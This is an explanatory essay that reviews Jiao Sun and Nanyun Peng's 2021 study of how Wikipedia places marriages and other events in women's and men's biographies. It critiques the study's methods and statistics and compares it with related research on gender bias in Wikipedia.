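# "Men Are Elected, Women Are Married": Jiao Sun and Nanyun Peng on gender bias in Wikipedia biographies

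## What the paper asked and which biographies it examined

Many Wikipedia biographies of actors, writers and other public figures have separate Career and Personal Life sections. In *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married* (2021), the computer scientists Jiao Sun and Nanyun Peng used software to list the events in those sections and compared women's biographies with men's. They wanted to know whether some events, such as weddings or elections, are associated more with one gender than the other. They reported that marriages and divorces appear more often in women's Career sections than in men's.

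Sun and Peng's first example is a couple, the actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers. In 1930 Young, aged 17, eloped with Withers, aged 26, to Yuma, Arizona. The marriage was annulled the next year, just as their second film together, *Too Young to Marry*, came out. Wikipedia told this story under Career in Young's article and under Personal Life in Withers's, in much the same words. Because the two were co-stars, an editor could justify either section, but it is hard to justify using a different one for each spouse. Young's article now mentions the elopement twice, once among her films and once in a passage on her three marriages. Sun and Peng chose this pair because it illustrates the pattern, so the example clarifies their question but doesn't show how common the pattern is.

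Sun and Peng published the paper in August 2021 as a short paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. Sun had been a doctoral student at the University of Southern California since 2019 and worked closely with Peng, who had affiliations there and at the University of California, Los Angeles. Peng lists the paper as a best-paper nominee. Wikimedia Research, part of the foundation behind Wikipedia, scheduled a talk on it by Sun for a public showcase on gender and equity in March 2023.

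Sun and Peng chose Wikipedia because people trust it. Scientists and courts cite it, and bias in such a source could affect how readers see whole groups of people.

### Events, trigger words and bias

Sun and Peng use "event" to mean something that happens at a particular time and place and involves participants. In event detection, software finds events by identifying trigger words, the verbs and nouns that signal them, such as "eloped", "married" or "election".

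Some researchers want a fuller record of each event, with the participants, time and place. For the elopement, that record would include both names, the year and the town. Sun and Peng recorded only the trigger word, because text collections annotated that way usually cover a much broader range of events. But the trigger word alone doesn't show whose event it was. Young played a woman who marries a Nazi war criminal in *The Stranger* (1946), so a sentence about that role in her Career section could add a marriage to the count.

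Sun and Peng examine events rather than counting every word because they see human activity as essentially a sequence of events, so the events that people write down, and how often they do so, influence readers' idea of society. They also argue that events reveal gender differences more efficiently than raw text, since much of the text has nothing to do with what anyone did.

An earlier study, *Event2Mind* (Rashkin, Sap and colleagues, 2018), collected everyday events together with the likely intentions and reactions of the people involved, then applied the method to film scripts. In the scripts, women tended to act to help others and men to achieve something. Sun and Peng asked only which events occur in women's biographies and which in men's, leaving motives aside.

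Sun and Peng define gender bias as "the asymmetric association of events with females and males". This broad statistical definition covers differences in how the subjects lived as well as differences in how editors wrote about them. If the male writers in the sample stood for election more often than the female writers, "election" would count as a biased event even if every editor had been fair. The section headings help somewhat to separate the two, because putting a wedding under Career is an editor's decision regardless of the marriage rate. But if one group marries more often, editors also have more opportunities to misplace its weddings.

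Sun and Peng compare only two genders. They acknowledge that this does not represent real diversity, and say they left out other genders because there is little online material about gender minorities.

### The biographies

Sun and Peng collected material on 10,412 celebrities in eight occupations. They preferred celebrities because their pages are easier to obtain and because many editors constantly revise them, so the text should reflect a general view of what matters in a life more than one writer's taste. Sun and Peng released the sections they collected, the events they extracted and their code.

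| Occupation | Collected: women | Collected: men | Career section: women | Career section: men | Personal Life section: women | Personal Life section: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | 464 | 469 | 464 | 469 | 464 | 469 |
| Writer | 1,372 | 2,466 | 455 | 611 | 319 | 347 |
| Comedian | 642 | 1,200 | 380 | 655 | 298 | 510 |
| Artist | 701 | 100 | 193 | 30 | 60 | 18 |
| Chef | 176 | 350 | 81 | 141 | 72 | 95 |
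| Dancer | 812 | 465 | 334 | 167 | 286 | 127 |
| Podcaster | 149 | 361 | 87 | 183 | 83 | 182 |
| Musician | 136 | 549 | 39 | 136 | 21 | 78 |
| All | 4,452 | 5,960 | 2,033 | 2,392 | 1,603 | 1,826 |

In their abstract, Sun and Peng describe their corpus (the text they studied) as "7,854 fragments from 10,412 celebrities". A fragment is one section, and there are 4,425 Career sections and 3,429 Personal Life sections. Nearly 6,000 of the celebrities have no Career section, and because every actor supplied two fragments, at least a third of the 10,412 must have supplied none. Their articles may use other headings, such as Politics or Background and Family, which Sun and Peng collected but did not analyse.

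The losses also vary by occupation. All 933 actors have both sections, but fewer than three in ten writers have a Career section. A gap that large suggests that Sun and Peng gathered the actors by a different rule. Either way, the findings apply to articles with a particular layout, and these articles may not be typical of Wikipedia biographies.

Layout could also matter, because if an article has no Personal Life section, an editor who wants to mention a wedding may have nowhere to put it except Career. In the table, at least 430 of the 2,033 women with a Career section (about 21 percent) have no Personal Life section, compared with at least 566 of the 2,392 men with a Career section (about 24 percent). These minimum figures allow only a rough check, but they give no sign that missing sections lead editors to put women's marriages under Career more often than men's.

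For each comparison, Sun and Peng took equal numbers of women and men from one occupation. This keeps the 2,466 male writers from outweighing the 1,372 female writers, and keeps a surplus of female dancers from making dancing look like a difference between the sexes. The smaller group therefore limits the size of each comparison. For Career sections, the limit is 464 people of each gender in acting and 455 among writers, but only 39 among musicians and 30 among artists. In such small samples, a few long articles can determine which events look typical of a gender. The Personal Life sections include even fewer people, with only 18 male artists and 21 female musicians, and Sun and Peng left both occupations out of that part of their results.

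Even when their numbers are equal, the women and men in an occupation may differ in age, nationality, period or fame, any of which could affect how much an article includes about a marriage.

### The detector and how well it works

The event detector came from Peng's earlier research. Han, Ning and Peng (2019), in *Joint Event and Temporal Relation Extraction with Shared Representations and Structured Prediction*, built a program that finds events and orders them in time as a single task, though Sun and Peng needed only the list of events. The program first turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects the words around it. A second network then processes the passage in both directions, and a scorer gives each word a probability of being an event. Another scorer predicts whether one event in a pair came before the other, after it, or has no time relation to it. The two sets of answers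 must be consistent, so one word can come "before" another only if both are events. A high probability that a pair has no relation therefore counts as evidence that at least one of the two words is not an event.

Han and colleagues trained one version of the program on TB-Dense, a small set of news articles with events marked by hand. Ning, Feng and colleagues reported in *Joint Reasoning for Temporal and Causal Relations* (2019) that the set has 36 documents. Han and colleagues used 22 for training, 5 for tuning and 9 for the final test.

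Sun and Peng chose this version because it scored better than one trained on a second news collection, MATRES, and because they believe most of Wikipedia's content comes from news. They report that more than 20 percent of Wikipedia's references are news articles, but that is well short of a majority. A better argument, which they do not make, is that only verbs count as events in MATRES, so a detector trained on it might well have missed nouns such as "wedding" and "marriage".

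Precision and recall are the usual measures of such a program. Precision is the share of detected events that are real, and recall is the share of real events that the program detects. Han and colleagues report that their program mistook "according" in "according to the statement" for an event, which lowers precision, and missed "open" in a sentence about developers who might open up Microsoft's Kinect, which lowers recall. F1 combines the two measures as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and is high only when both are high.

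Sun and Peng had two volunteers mark the events in 10,508 sentences from Career sections, 5,543 about women and 4,965 about men, to see whether a detector trained on news would work on biographies. The volunteers had experience with the task and were not involved in the project. The results appear below, in percent, next to those from the news articles.

| Text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
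| News test articles (TB-Dense) | 89.2 | 92.6 | 90.9 |
| Career sections, women | 95.3 | 87.1 | 91.0 |
| Career sections, men | 93.4 | 89.8 | 91.6 |
| Career sections, both | 93.5 | 89.8 | 91.6 |

The detector's F1 score is about the same on Wikipedia as on news, and about the same on text about women as on text about men. It could not score much higher, since Han and colleagues note that human annotators agree on only 87 percent of events in TimeBank, the older news collection from which TB-Dense comes.

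Sun and Peng report no rate of agreement between the two volunteers who did the check, and they took no sentences from Personal Life sections for it. The volunteers also used a different definition of an event from the one used for the training data. They followed the Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Events* (2005), under which annotators mark only 33 kinds of event. The list includes marrying, divorcing, being born and winning an election, but not starring in a film or publishing a novel. TimeBank's annotators used a much broader scheme, TimeML. In *TimeML Annotation Guidelines, Version 1.1*, Saurí, Littman and colleagues (2004) count almost anything that happens as an event, along with verbs of reporting such as "say", verbs such as "begin" and "stop", hopes, attempts and some states.

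If the volunteers had kept strictly to the ACE list, a detector trained on the wider scheme should have produced many apparent false alarms, but its precision was higher on the biographies than on news. The volunteers most likely took the general idea of an event from ACE and ignored the restricted list, which fits Sun and Peng's instruction to mark every trigger word. This leaves some doubt about what counted as a correct answer.

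The recall figures are also inconsistent. Sun and Peng report 87.1 for women's sentences, 89.8 for men's, and 89.8 for the two together, but the combined figure should fall between the other two, at about 88.4. One of the three is presumably wrong. If it is the men's figure, the true recall on men's sentences would be nearer 93, and the gap between the genders would be about six points instead of three.

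If the women's text and the men's text each contained 1,000 real events, the printed figures imply that the detector would find 871 of the women's and 898 of the men's. It would also report about 43 false events for women and 63 for men, so its total count would be about 5 percent lower for women. An event equally common in both texts would therefore look slightly rarer among women, which would make it harder to find that marriages are more frequent in women's Career sections.

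Even that small effect disappears if the detector misses all kinds of event at the same rate, because Sun and Peng compare each event's count with the count of all other events for the same gender. The results would be meaningfully distorted only if the detector's accuracy on particular words differed by gender, for example if it caught "married" more reliably in sentences about women than in sentences about men. An average over 10,508 sentences cannot rule that out, so Sun and Peng also tested the detector on individual words.

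## How gendered events were measured and what was found

Sun and Peng first ranked the detected events by how unevenly they occur in women's and men's sections, to choose which words to test. For each occupation, they counted how often each event occurs in the women's Career sections and in the men's, then did the same for Personal Life. They reduced words to their dictionary form before counting, so "divorces" and "divorced" should count as one event. However, "marriage" and "wedding" remain separate, "marry" and "married" both appear in the results, and Sun and Peng never combine these four words into one count of marriages.

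### The odds ratio

The ranking uses the odds ratio, a measure common in medical research. An event's odds are its own count divided by the count of all other events. Sun and Peng divide the odds in men's sections by the odds in women's:

odds ratio = (m / M) ÷ (f / F)

Here m is the event's count in the men's sections and M is the count of all other events there, while f and F are the same counts for the women's sections. A ratio of 1 means the event is equally common in both, a higher ratio means it is more common in the men's sections, and a lower ratio means it is more common in the women's.

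As a hypothetical example, suppose that men's Career sections in one occupation contain 5,000 events, 20 of them marriages, and that women's also contain 5,000, 60 of them marriages. The odds that an event is a marriage are 20/4,980, or about 0.0040, for men and 60/4,940, or about 0.0121, for women. Dividing the men's odds by the women's gives an odds ratio of about 0.33, so marriage is strongly associated with women.

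The ratio compares shares of events, not marriages per person. If the men's sections contained 60 marriages among 10,000 events and the women's contained 60 among 5,000, the ratio would be about 0.5 even though the number of marriages was equal. Marriage can therefore look more common in a group than it is if the group's Career sections are shorter or list fewer films and prizes.

Sun and Peng sorted the events by this ratio and kept those at the two ends. They ignored events such as "work", which are about equally common for both genders.

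### Calibration

Earlier research had found gender bias in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, so Sun and Peng wanted to make sure that their detector wasn't creating the differences. They took the 50 events that leaned most towards each gender and put each through a test:

1. They collected every sentence in which the detector had found the event, checked these by hand and discarded the mistakes.
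2. They replaced the celebrity's first name in each sentence with 50 female names and 50 male names, changing pronouns and titles to match, to make 100 copies. If a sentence had no first name, they swapped only the pronouns and other gendered words.
3. They ran the detector on the copies and measured its recall for women and for men.
4. If the two recall figures differed by more than 0.05, they divided each gender's original count by the recall for that gender, then ranked the events again.

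Suppose the detector in the invented example finds "marriage" in 90 percent of the male copies and 80 percent of the female ones. The difference is above 0.05, so the men's count becomes 20/0.90, or about 22, and the women's becomes 60/0.80, or 75. The odds ratio drops from 0.33 to about 0.29, because the detector had missed a larger share of the women's marriages and so understated the gap.

The detector did equally well on the female and male copies for most events, so few counts needed correcting. It had low recall on a few events, which Sun and Peng suggest is probably because swapping words makes such programs less accurate. The fixed threshold of 0.05 works badly for these events. If recall were 0.14 for men and 0.10 for women, the difference would be too small to trigger a correction, but the odds ratio would be 40 percent too high.

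The printed formula for the correction also contains what is almost certainly a misprint. It divides the count by precision, while the text describes recall. Every copied sentence contains the event, so precision would always be 1 and the correction would never change the count.

A bigger problem is that the test used only sentences the detector had already handled correctly. It can show whether changing "Emily" to "Mike" makes the detector miss "married", but it can't reveal events the detector had already missed. If editors more often describe men's marriages in phrases that the detector misses, perhaps "tied the knot", those sentences never enter the test and the men's count stays too low. The sentences that two volunteers had marked for the accuracy check would have been a better source, at least for common words, because the volunteers also marked events that the detector missed.

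### Career sections

The table shows the events that lean most towards each gender in Career sections after calibration. It lists marriage, wedding, divorce and birth separately as family events.

| Occupation | Women's top five: family events | Women's top five: other events | Men's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | divorce, marriage, wedding | involve, organize | argue, election, protest, rise, shoot |
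| Acting | divorce, wedding | guest, name, commit | support, arrest, war, sue, trial |
| Comedian | birth, wedding | eliminate, relocate, partner | enjoy, hear, cause, buy, conceive |
| Podcaster | married | land, interview, portray, report | direct, ask, provide, continue, bring |
| Dancer | married, marriage | depart, arrive, organize | drop, team, choreograph, explore, break |
| Artist | none | paint, exhibit, include, return, teach | start, found, feature, award, begin |
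| Chef | none | hire, meet, debut, eliminate, sign | include, focus, explore, award, raise |
| Musician | none | run, record, death, found, contribute | sign, direct, produce, premier, open |

Family events are in the women's top five for five of the eight occupations. No family event appears in the men's top ten for any occupation. If family events were equally likely to lean toward either gender, they would lean the same way in all five occupations about one time in 16, just short of the usual one-in-20 standard for statistical significance. But this rough calculation doesn't account for the two or three family events in several of the women's lists.

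The five occupations with family events also have the five largest samples. The same pattern may therefore exist among musicians and artists, but with too few biographies to detect it. That explanation is less convincing for chefs, since the sample has nearly as many of them as podcasters (81 of each gender against 87). Events such as "hire", "debut" and "eliminate" are more strongly associated with female chefs, which suggests that much of the text in their Career sections is about televised cooking contests.

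The first half of the paper's title, "Men Are Elected", has much less support than the second. "Election" is in the men's top five only for writers, and a few politicians who also wrote books could have put it there. It comes sixth for male podcasters, and "vote" comes sixth for male actors.

Some of the actors' events may be fictional, like Loretta Young's marriage in *The Stranger*. These could include "war" and "trial" for the men and "wedding" and "divorce" for the women. Film titles such as *My Best Friend's Wedding* (1997) could also add to the count. Sun and Peng checked sentences by hand to see whether the detector had found a real event, but they do not report how many of the marriages were the celebrity's own. Film plots are less likely to explain the results for the dancers, whose top ten includes "married", "marriage" and "divorce".

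Even a celebrity's own marriage can belong in an account of her career, as in two of the sentences that Sun and Peng use to illustrate calibration. Carole Baskin, who later became known for her big-cat sanctuary, married her second husband and joined his property business. The dancer Indrani Rahman became the first Miss India in 1952 "although married, and with a child", and the marriage is mentioned because it made her win unusual. Moving either marriage to Personal Life would leave the account of her career incomplete. Sun and Peng do not estimate how many of the marriages they counted are relevant to the subject's career.

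### Personal Life sections

In Personal Life sections, family events are again associated more with women in most of the six occupations that Sun and Peng report. "Birth" is among the top five events for female writers and comedians, "pregnant" and "wedding" for female actors, and "marry" for female dancers.

Podcasters are an exception. "Born" is in the men's top five, and "birth" and "divorce" are in their top ten, although "date" is first on the women's list.

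The results for chefs are harder to interpret because words for much the same event lean towards different genders. "Birth" and "divorce" are in the men's top five, while "born" and "death" are in the women's. In the longer lists, "wedding" leans towards men and "marriage" towards women. With at most 72 chefs of each gender, chance could easily produce this. Combining the counts for all the marriage words, and for all the birth words, would have given a more reliable answer.

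Sun and Peng also conclude that men's professional achievements, such as awards, appear even in their Personal Life sections. Among the men's lists, only the one for dancers includes "award". "Publish" for male writers and "release" for male podcasters also fit, but "record", "honor" and "rap" are in the top ten for female actors. The evidence for this conclusion is much weaker than the evidence about women's marriages.

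### Comparing the events with wider gender associations

Sun and Peng then used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to see whether the selected events also have gendered associations in other writing. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Sun and Peng used GloVe, a popular embedding built from much more text than the biographies they studied.

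WEAT takes each event's average similarity to eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and subtracts its average similarity to eight male words, such as "he" and "son". Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent two words, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. WEAT then compares the results for the women's events with those for the men's. A positive score means the women's events are relatively closer to the female words, and a negative score means the men's events are.

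Sun and Peng calculated one score from the selected events and another from all the words in the sections except very common ones such as "the".

| Occupation | Career: selected events | Career: all words | Personal Life: selected events | Personal Life: all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 1.51 | -0.17 | 0.31 | -0.05 |
| Acting | 0.88 | -0.19 | 0.54 | -0.14 |
| Comedian | 0.54 | -0.19 | 0.07 | -0.07 |
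| Podcaster | 0.53 | -0.24 | 0.57 | -0.13 |
| Dancer | 0.22 | -0.14 | 0.41 | -0.03 |
| Artist | 0.17 | -0.02 | not reported | not reported |
| Chef | -0.38 | -0.13 | -0.80 | -0.02 |
| Musician | -0.41 | -0.19 | not reported | not reported |

Because most of the event scores are further from zero, Sun and Peng argue that events reveal gender bias more effectively than raw text. The comparison is unfair because they selected the events for being unevenly distributed between women and men, but didn't select the other words this way. Most ordinary words occur in both women's and men's biographies, so the two full lists overlap heavily and their score will be close to zero. A fair test would compare the score of the most skewed events with that of the most skewed words of every kind. Sun and Peng released a WEAT script that accepts any lists of words, so other researchers could run this test.

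The scores are still useful as an outside check. For writers and actors, the events that lean towards women in Wikipedia biographies are also more closely associated with female words in general writing, as one would expect of "wedding" and "divorce". This suggests that the lists reflect familiar stereotypes, but it doesn't show whether the differences between the biographies are larger than chance would produce.

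The size of the scores is harder to interpret, partly because the formula Sun and Peng printed doesn't match their stated range of -2 to 2. The formula adds up the values for the women's events and subtracts the total for the men's. In *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) distinguish this result from WEAT's effect size, which divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary. They prove that the effect size always lies between -2 and 2, so Sun and Peng probably reported effect sizes and printed the wrong formula. The scores for all words also support this explanation, since a difference between totals over thousands of words would probably be much further from zero.

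Even when read as effect sizes, the scores do not reliably rank the occupations by bias. Schröder and colleagues show that the effect size rises when the values within each group are more alike, even if the groups are no further apart. In one of their experiments, a set of job titles that separated more cleanly by gender scored lower than a set with more overlap. They recommend using WEAT with a p-value (the probability of so large a result by chance) to confirm that a bias exists, not to measure its size. Sun and Peng give no p-values for their scores. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

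### Could the differences be due to chance?

If Sun and Peng had divided the biographies into two groups at random, some events would still have leaned towards one group, and a ranking would still have had a top five. To rule out chance, they would have needed to show that the differences between men's and women's biographies were larger than those between random groups.

Sun and Peng tested what they call the "significance" of the results by checking how common the selected events were. The events ranked among the most frequent 10 percent for the gender they leaned towards and among the top 40 percent for the other gender. This shows that the lists do not consist of very rare words, but it provides no p-value or margin of error. Word counts tend to fall steeply with rank, so a word in the top 40 percent may have only a few mentions.

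This check also contradicts the abstract's claim that Wikipedia mixes personal and professional events "for females but not for males". If the events more associated with women are also fairly common in men's Career sections, editors put men's marriages there too, but less often.

A confidence interval would have shown how precise each odds ratio is. *Measures of frequency and effect in clinical research* gives the usual formula for a 95 percent interval:

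exp(ln(odds ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

The letters a to d stand for the four counts in the odds ratio. In the invented example, before calibration, men have 20 marriages among 5,000 events and women have 60 among 5,000, and the interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.55. The whole interval is below 1, so the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. With a tenth of the data, 2 marriages among 500 events for men and 6 among 500 for women, the odds ratio is still 0.33, but the interval runs from about 0.07 to 1.65. Because that interval includes 1, marriage could be more common among either men's or women's events.

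The true uncertainty would be greater than this formula gives. It treats every mention as independent, but a single article about an actor with five marriages can add a dozen mentions. Sun and Peng also picked the most extreme results from many events, and some of those will be extreme by chance. Shuffling the gender labels among the articles many times and repeating the ranking each time would address both problems. The data Sun and Peng released would allow this test.

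### Advice to editors and stated limitations

Sun and Peng recommend that editors reorganise existing pages to put marriages and divorces under Personal Life and awards under Career, whatever the person's gender. They ask new contributors to separate personal and career events from the start, and ask the Wikipedia community to write formal guidelines and train editors to notice their implicit biases. They argue that mixing personal and career events reinforces stereotypes and could lead to discrimination over careers, marriage and parenthood, although they did not study how readers respond to the biographies.

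For couples like Loretta Young and Grant Withers, the advice makes sense whatever the statistics show, because the same elopement should be in the same section of both articles. A strict rule would work less well for someone like Baskin, whose marriage changed her work. Moving weddings out of Career would also add family events to women's Personal Life sections, where such events are already more associated with women than with men in most occupations.

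Sun and Peng acknowledge that their study covers only celebrities and two genders, and that it cannot represent the views of every group. They also warn that someone could use their corpus to generate text that emphasizes gender stereotypes, and they leave a closer study of the detector's errors on altered sentences to future work. They do not list as limitations the lack of significance tests or the possibility that the women and men differed in age, period or fame.

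## Other studies of how Wikipedia describes women and men

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Biographical Structure from Text* (2014), Bamman and Smith sorted the events in 242,970 Wikipedia biographies into types and found that women's biographies were far more likely than men's to mention marriage and divorce. Sun and Peng, writing seven years later, do not cite this work and call their own paper the "first event-centric study" of gender bias in a Wikipedia corpus.

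### An earlier study of life events

Bamman and Smith used the English Wikipedia of January 2014. They looked for sentences that mention the article's subject and a single date, and kept people born after 1800 whose articles had at least five such sentences. They treated each sentence as one event, which their program reduced to its main words and the subject's age. For example, a sentence about the architect Frank Lloyd Wright entering university in 1886 became "admitted university wisconsin madison special student", with the age 19.

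The program then sorted 2.3 million events into 500 classes, without a list of what to look for. It grouped sentences that used similar words and described people at similar ages, and took account of which classes tend to occur in the same biography. One class had words such as "drafted" and "professional career" and an average age of 22. Another had "divorce", "marriage", "filed" and "separated" and an average age of 39.

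Women made up 14.8 percent of the subjects, so they would make up about the same share of each class if the events were evenly spread. They made up 0.2 percent of the sports draft class, 39.4 percent of the divorce class and 49.9 percent of a class about the birth of children. Professional leagues draft very few women, which explains the draft figure, but the divorce figure is more surprising because most divorces involve one man and one woman.

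Bamman and Smith checked the result by counting words directly. Some form of "divorce" appeared in 5.0 percent of women's biographies and 1.4 percent of men's, and some form of "marry" or "marriage" appeared in 25.7 percent of women's and 14.5 percent of men's. Chance cannot explain gaps this large in so many biographies. Dividing the men's odds of mentioning divorce by the women's, as in Sun and Peng's ranking, gives an odds ratio of about 0.26 (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.28). Each biography counts only once here, so a person with several marriages can't distort the result.

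Sun and Peng's claim to be first therefore holds only in a narrow sense. They may well have been the first to study gender bias in Wikipedia with a detector that finds trigger words, but Bamman and Smith had already compared events by gender, in over 20 times as many biographies and with significance tests. Sun and Peng's main addition was to record where in the article each event appears. In Bamman and Smith's data, an article with every marriage under Career would look the same as one with every marriage under Personal Life. Sun and Peng also compared women and men within one occupation, which Bamman and Smith did not.

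### Words about marriage and family

Three other studies from the same period counted words instead of events. In *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (2015), Wagner, Garcia and colleagues compared articles in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian and Russian about people from three lists of notable figures. They trained a program to predict a subject's gender from the words in the article, then had native speakers sort the 150 most predictive words in each language by topic.

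In *First Women, Second Sex*, Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer (2015) studied 893,380 English-language biographies, focusing on the lead section (the summary at the top of an article) and the infobox (the panel of basic facts beside it). In *Women Through the Glass-Ceiling*, Wagner, Graells-Garrido and Garcia (2016) also used lead sections, but separated people born before 1900 from those born later. They listed the 200 words and two-word phrases most strongly associated with each gender.

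| Study | Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamman and Smith | Biographies that mention divorce | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Bamman and Smith | Biographies that mention marriage | 25.7% | 14.5% |
| Wagner and colleagues, 2015 | Share of the 150 most useful words that concern family, relationships or gender | 23–32% | 0–4% |
| Graells-Garrido and colleagues | Biographies with a spouse in the infobox | 6.9% | 1.6% |
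| Wagner and colleagues, 2016 | Share of the top 200 words that concern family or relationships, people born before 1900 | 8% | 0.5% |
| Wagner and colleagues, 2016 | The same, people born in 1900 or later | 5% | 0.5% |

Words that apply to both spouses are better evidence than "husband" that editors write more about women's marriages. In the 2015 study by Wagner and colleagues, "husband" was 9.2 times as common in women's English articles as in men's. It would be more common in women's articles even if editors wrote equally about everyone's marriage, because most married women have a husband and most married men have a wife. The stem "divorc", which applies to both spouses, was 4.4 times as common in women's articles in English, and between 4.2 and 4.8 times as common in the other five languages.

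Despite these ratios, 61 percent of the biographies that mention divorce in Bamman and Smith's data are about men, because Wikipedia has many more biographies of men.

The imbalance also seems to be about spouses more than family in general. Graells-Garrido and colleagues found no significant difference between women and men across a list of 43 family words. "Daughter" appeared in 6.8 percent of women's lead sections, and "son" in 7.0 percent of men's. But "her husband", which appeared in 4.1 percent of women's lead sections, was among the phrases most strongly associated with women.

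For people born in 1900 or later, Wagner and colleagues (2016) report no statistically significant difference in topics (p = 0.14). That p-value looks too high. The percentages imply that 10 of the women's 200 words concern family or relationships, compared with 1 of the men's. A standard chi-square test on the full set of counts, which also includes words about gender, gives a p-value of about 0.03. The imbalance is smaller for people born more recently, but these figures don't show that it has disappeared.

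### Confounding and matched comparisons

None of these word counts compares women and men in the same occupation, so the results could be confounded by occupation. A confounder is a third factor, related both to gender and to what an article contains, that can create a difference or hide one. Graells-Garrido and colleagues found that women were 25 percent of the artists on Wikipedia, a group that includes actors, but 9 percent of the athletes.

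Suppose that 30 percent of actors' articles and 10 percent of athletes' articles mention a marriage, whatever the person's gender. If 60 percent of the women are actors and 40 percent are athletes, 22 percent of the women's articles will mention a marriage. If 20 percent of the men are actors and 80 percent are athletes, the figure for men will be 14 percent. Someone who compared only these totals could conclude that editors write more about women's marriages, even though they treated women and men in each occupation alike.

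Sun and Peng dealt with this problem by comparing actors with actors and writers with writers. Field, Park and colleagues went further in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (2022) by pairing each woman with a similar man. They chose the pairs using the categories that editors attach to articles, such as "American short story writers", which can combine nationality, occupation and other traits.

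Their method gives more weight to rare categories, so two people who are both American short story writers are a better match than two who merely share the category "Living people". It also adjusts for the number of categories an article has. Dividing by the full number would favour articles with few categories, while making no adjustment would favour articles with many. Field and colleagues therefore divided each weight by a compromise:

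0.7 × 9.3 + 0.3 × n

Here n is the article's number of categories and 9.3 is the average across all articles. The divisor is about 7.7 for an article with 4 categories and 12.5 for one with 20, so a fivefold increase in categories raises it by about 60 percent. In tests on groups of articles drawn at random from a single category, this method produced closer matches overall than the five alternatives.

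Field and colleagues applied it to English biographies of living people from March 2020. They started with 108,915 cisgender women (women who are not transgender) and tried to match each with a cisgender man. After they discarded pairs with fewer than two categories in common, 64,828 pairs remained. The results therefore leave out about 40 percent of the women, including any whose careers have few male counterparts.

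Before matching, the words most typical of men's articles included "season", "League" and "club". After matching, these sports words dropped from the top of the list and "wife" appeared. "Actress" dropped from the top of the women's list, but "husband" stayed. Much of the original difference therefore came from occupation.

The matched lists provide less evidence about marriage. "Husband" and "wife" would each be typical of one gender even if editors mentioned marriages equally often for women and men, and the short lists in the paper contain no neutral word such as "married" or "divorce".

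In *Wikigender*, Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés (2022) took the lead sections of Wikipedia biographies from 2019, balanced the numbers of women and men in each occupation, and trained a program to predict gender from 132 common nouns and adjectives. They replaced gendered words with neutral ones, so that "actor" and "actress" became the same word. The program was right 62.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and "marriage" was the second most useful word for identifying women. Occupation alone therefore doesn't explain the association between women and marriage, although the women and men could still have differed in age or nationality.

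Earlier studies had mostly found women's articles to be longer, but Field and colleagues found that they averaged 668.9 words, compared with 792.4 for the matched men. The women's articles were also about 18 months newer on average and had fewer edits, which may explain some of the gap.

If the number of events rises in proportion to article length, this difference alone would lower Sun and Peng's odds ratio for marriage from 1 to about 0.84, even if women's and men's articles had the same number of marriages per article.

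Field and colleagues also measured the share of each article in the Personal Life section, since a longer section would suggest that editors write more about relationships. They report this share for non-binary people (8.5 percent, against 2.7 percent for their matches) and transgender women (7.3 percent, against 1.9 percent), whose sections often discuss gender identity. They do not report it for cisgender women, the group most comparable to Sun and Peng's.

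### Lives, sources and editors

Even when a study compares closely matched women and men, a difference in how often their articles mention marriage could have three causes. The women may have married or divorced more often. Newspapers and books may contain more about the women's marriages, and Wikipedia requires editors to rely on published sources. Or editors may have had equally full sources for both and mentioned marriage more often for women.

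In 2015, Wagner and colleagues left open whether the imbalance came from the media or from editors. They compared their results with an international index of gender inequality and found that wording was not noticeably more biased in languages spoken in more unequal countries. The rank correlation was only 0.09, but with just six languages it would have to be close to 0.9 to be statistically significant, so we can conclude very little from this.

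Graells-Garrido and colleagues put more of the responsibility on editors, as did Wagner and colleagues in 2016. Both groups point out that Wikipedia tells editors to write in their own words, so editors choose the wording. This is a good argument about phrasing, such as introducing a scientist as somebody's wife. It is a weaker argument about whether to mention a marriage at all, because the same rule requires editors to keep the meaning of their sources. An editor who faithfully summarises a profile that is mostly about a marriage will write about the marriage.

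Where an event appears in a biography is better evidence about editing, because editors choose whether to put a wedding under Career or Personal Life, even when a newspaper has reported it at length.

Placement is still an imperfect test, because marriages that changed a career, like Carole Baskin's, may be more common among women. Sources may also present a woman's marriage as a turning point in her work, and an editor may follow the sources' order.

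Sun and Peng's measure also only partly uses this advantage, because it compares marriages in Career sections with other events in Career sections. Suppose the women's articles mention 100 marriages, 20 of them under Career, and the men's mention 50, 10 of them under Career. The women's Career sections contain twice as many marriages, but editors put one in five there for both genders. The share of all mentioned marriages that appear under Career would separate where editors put marriages from how many they mention. Sun and Peng could calculate this share from their data for articles with both sections.

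Comparing married couples who both have articles would be better still. Each wedding would appear once for the woman and once for the man, as with Loretta Young and Grant Withers, and a large sample would show whether their case is typical.

### Who has a biography now

Women's share of English Wikipedia biographies has risen slowly. It was 15.5 percent in the 2014 data that Graells-Garrido and colleagues used and 16.6 percent in the 2019 data that Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés used. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, put it at about 20 percent.

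These shares depend on how many women have had the kinds of career that Wikipedia covers. To measure coverage more fairly, researchers can list everyone in a profession and check who has an article. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar did this in 2026 for 2,104 women and 3,721 men on the biology faculties of US research universities. According to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers ...*, 9.36 percent of the women and 7.47 percent of the men had a biography.

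This gap is smaller than the one among full professors, because they are the most likely to have a biography and only 30 percent of them are women. Within that rank, 19.42 percent of women and 12.66 percent of men had a biography.

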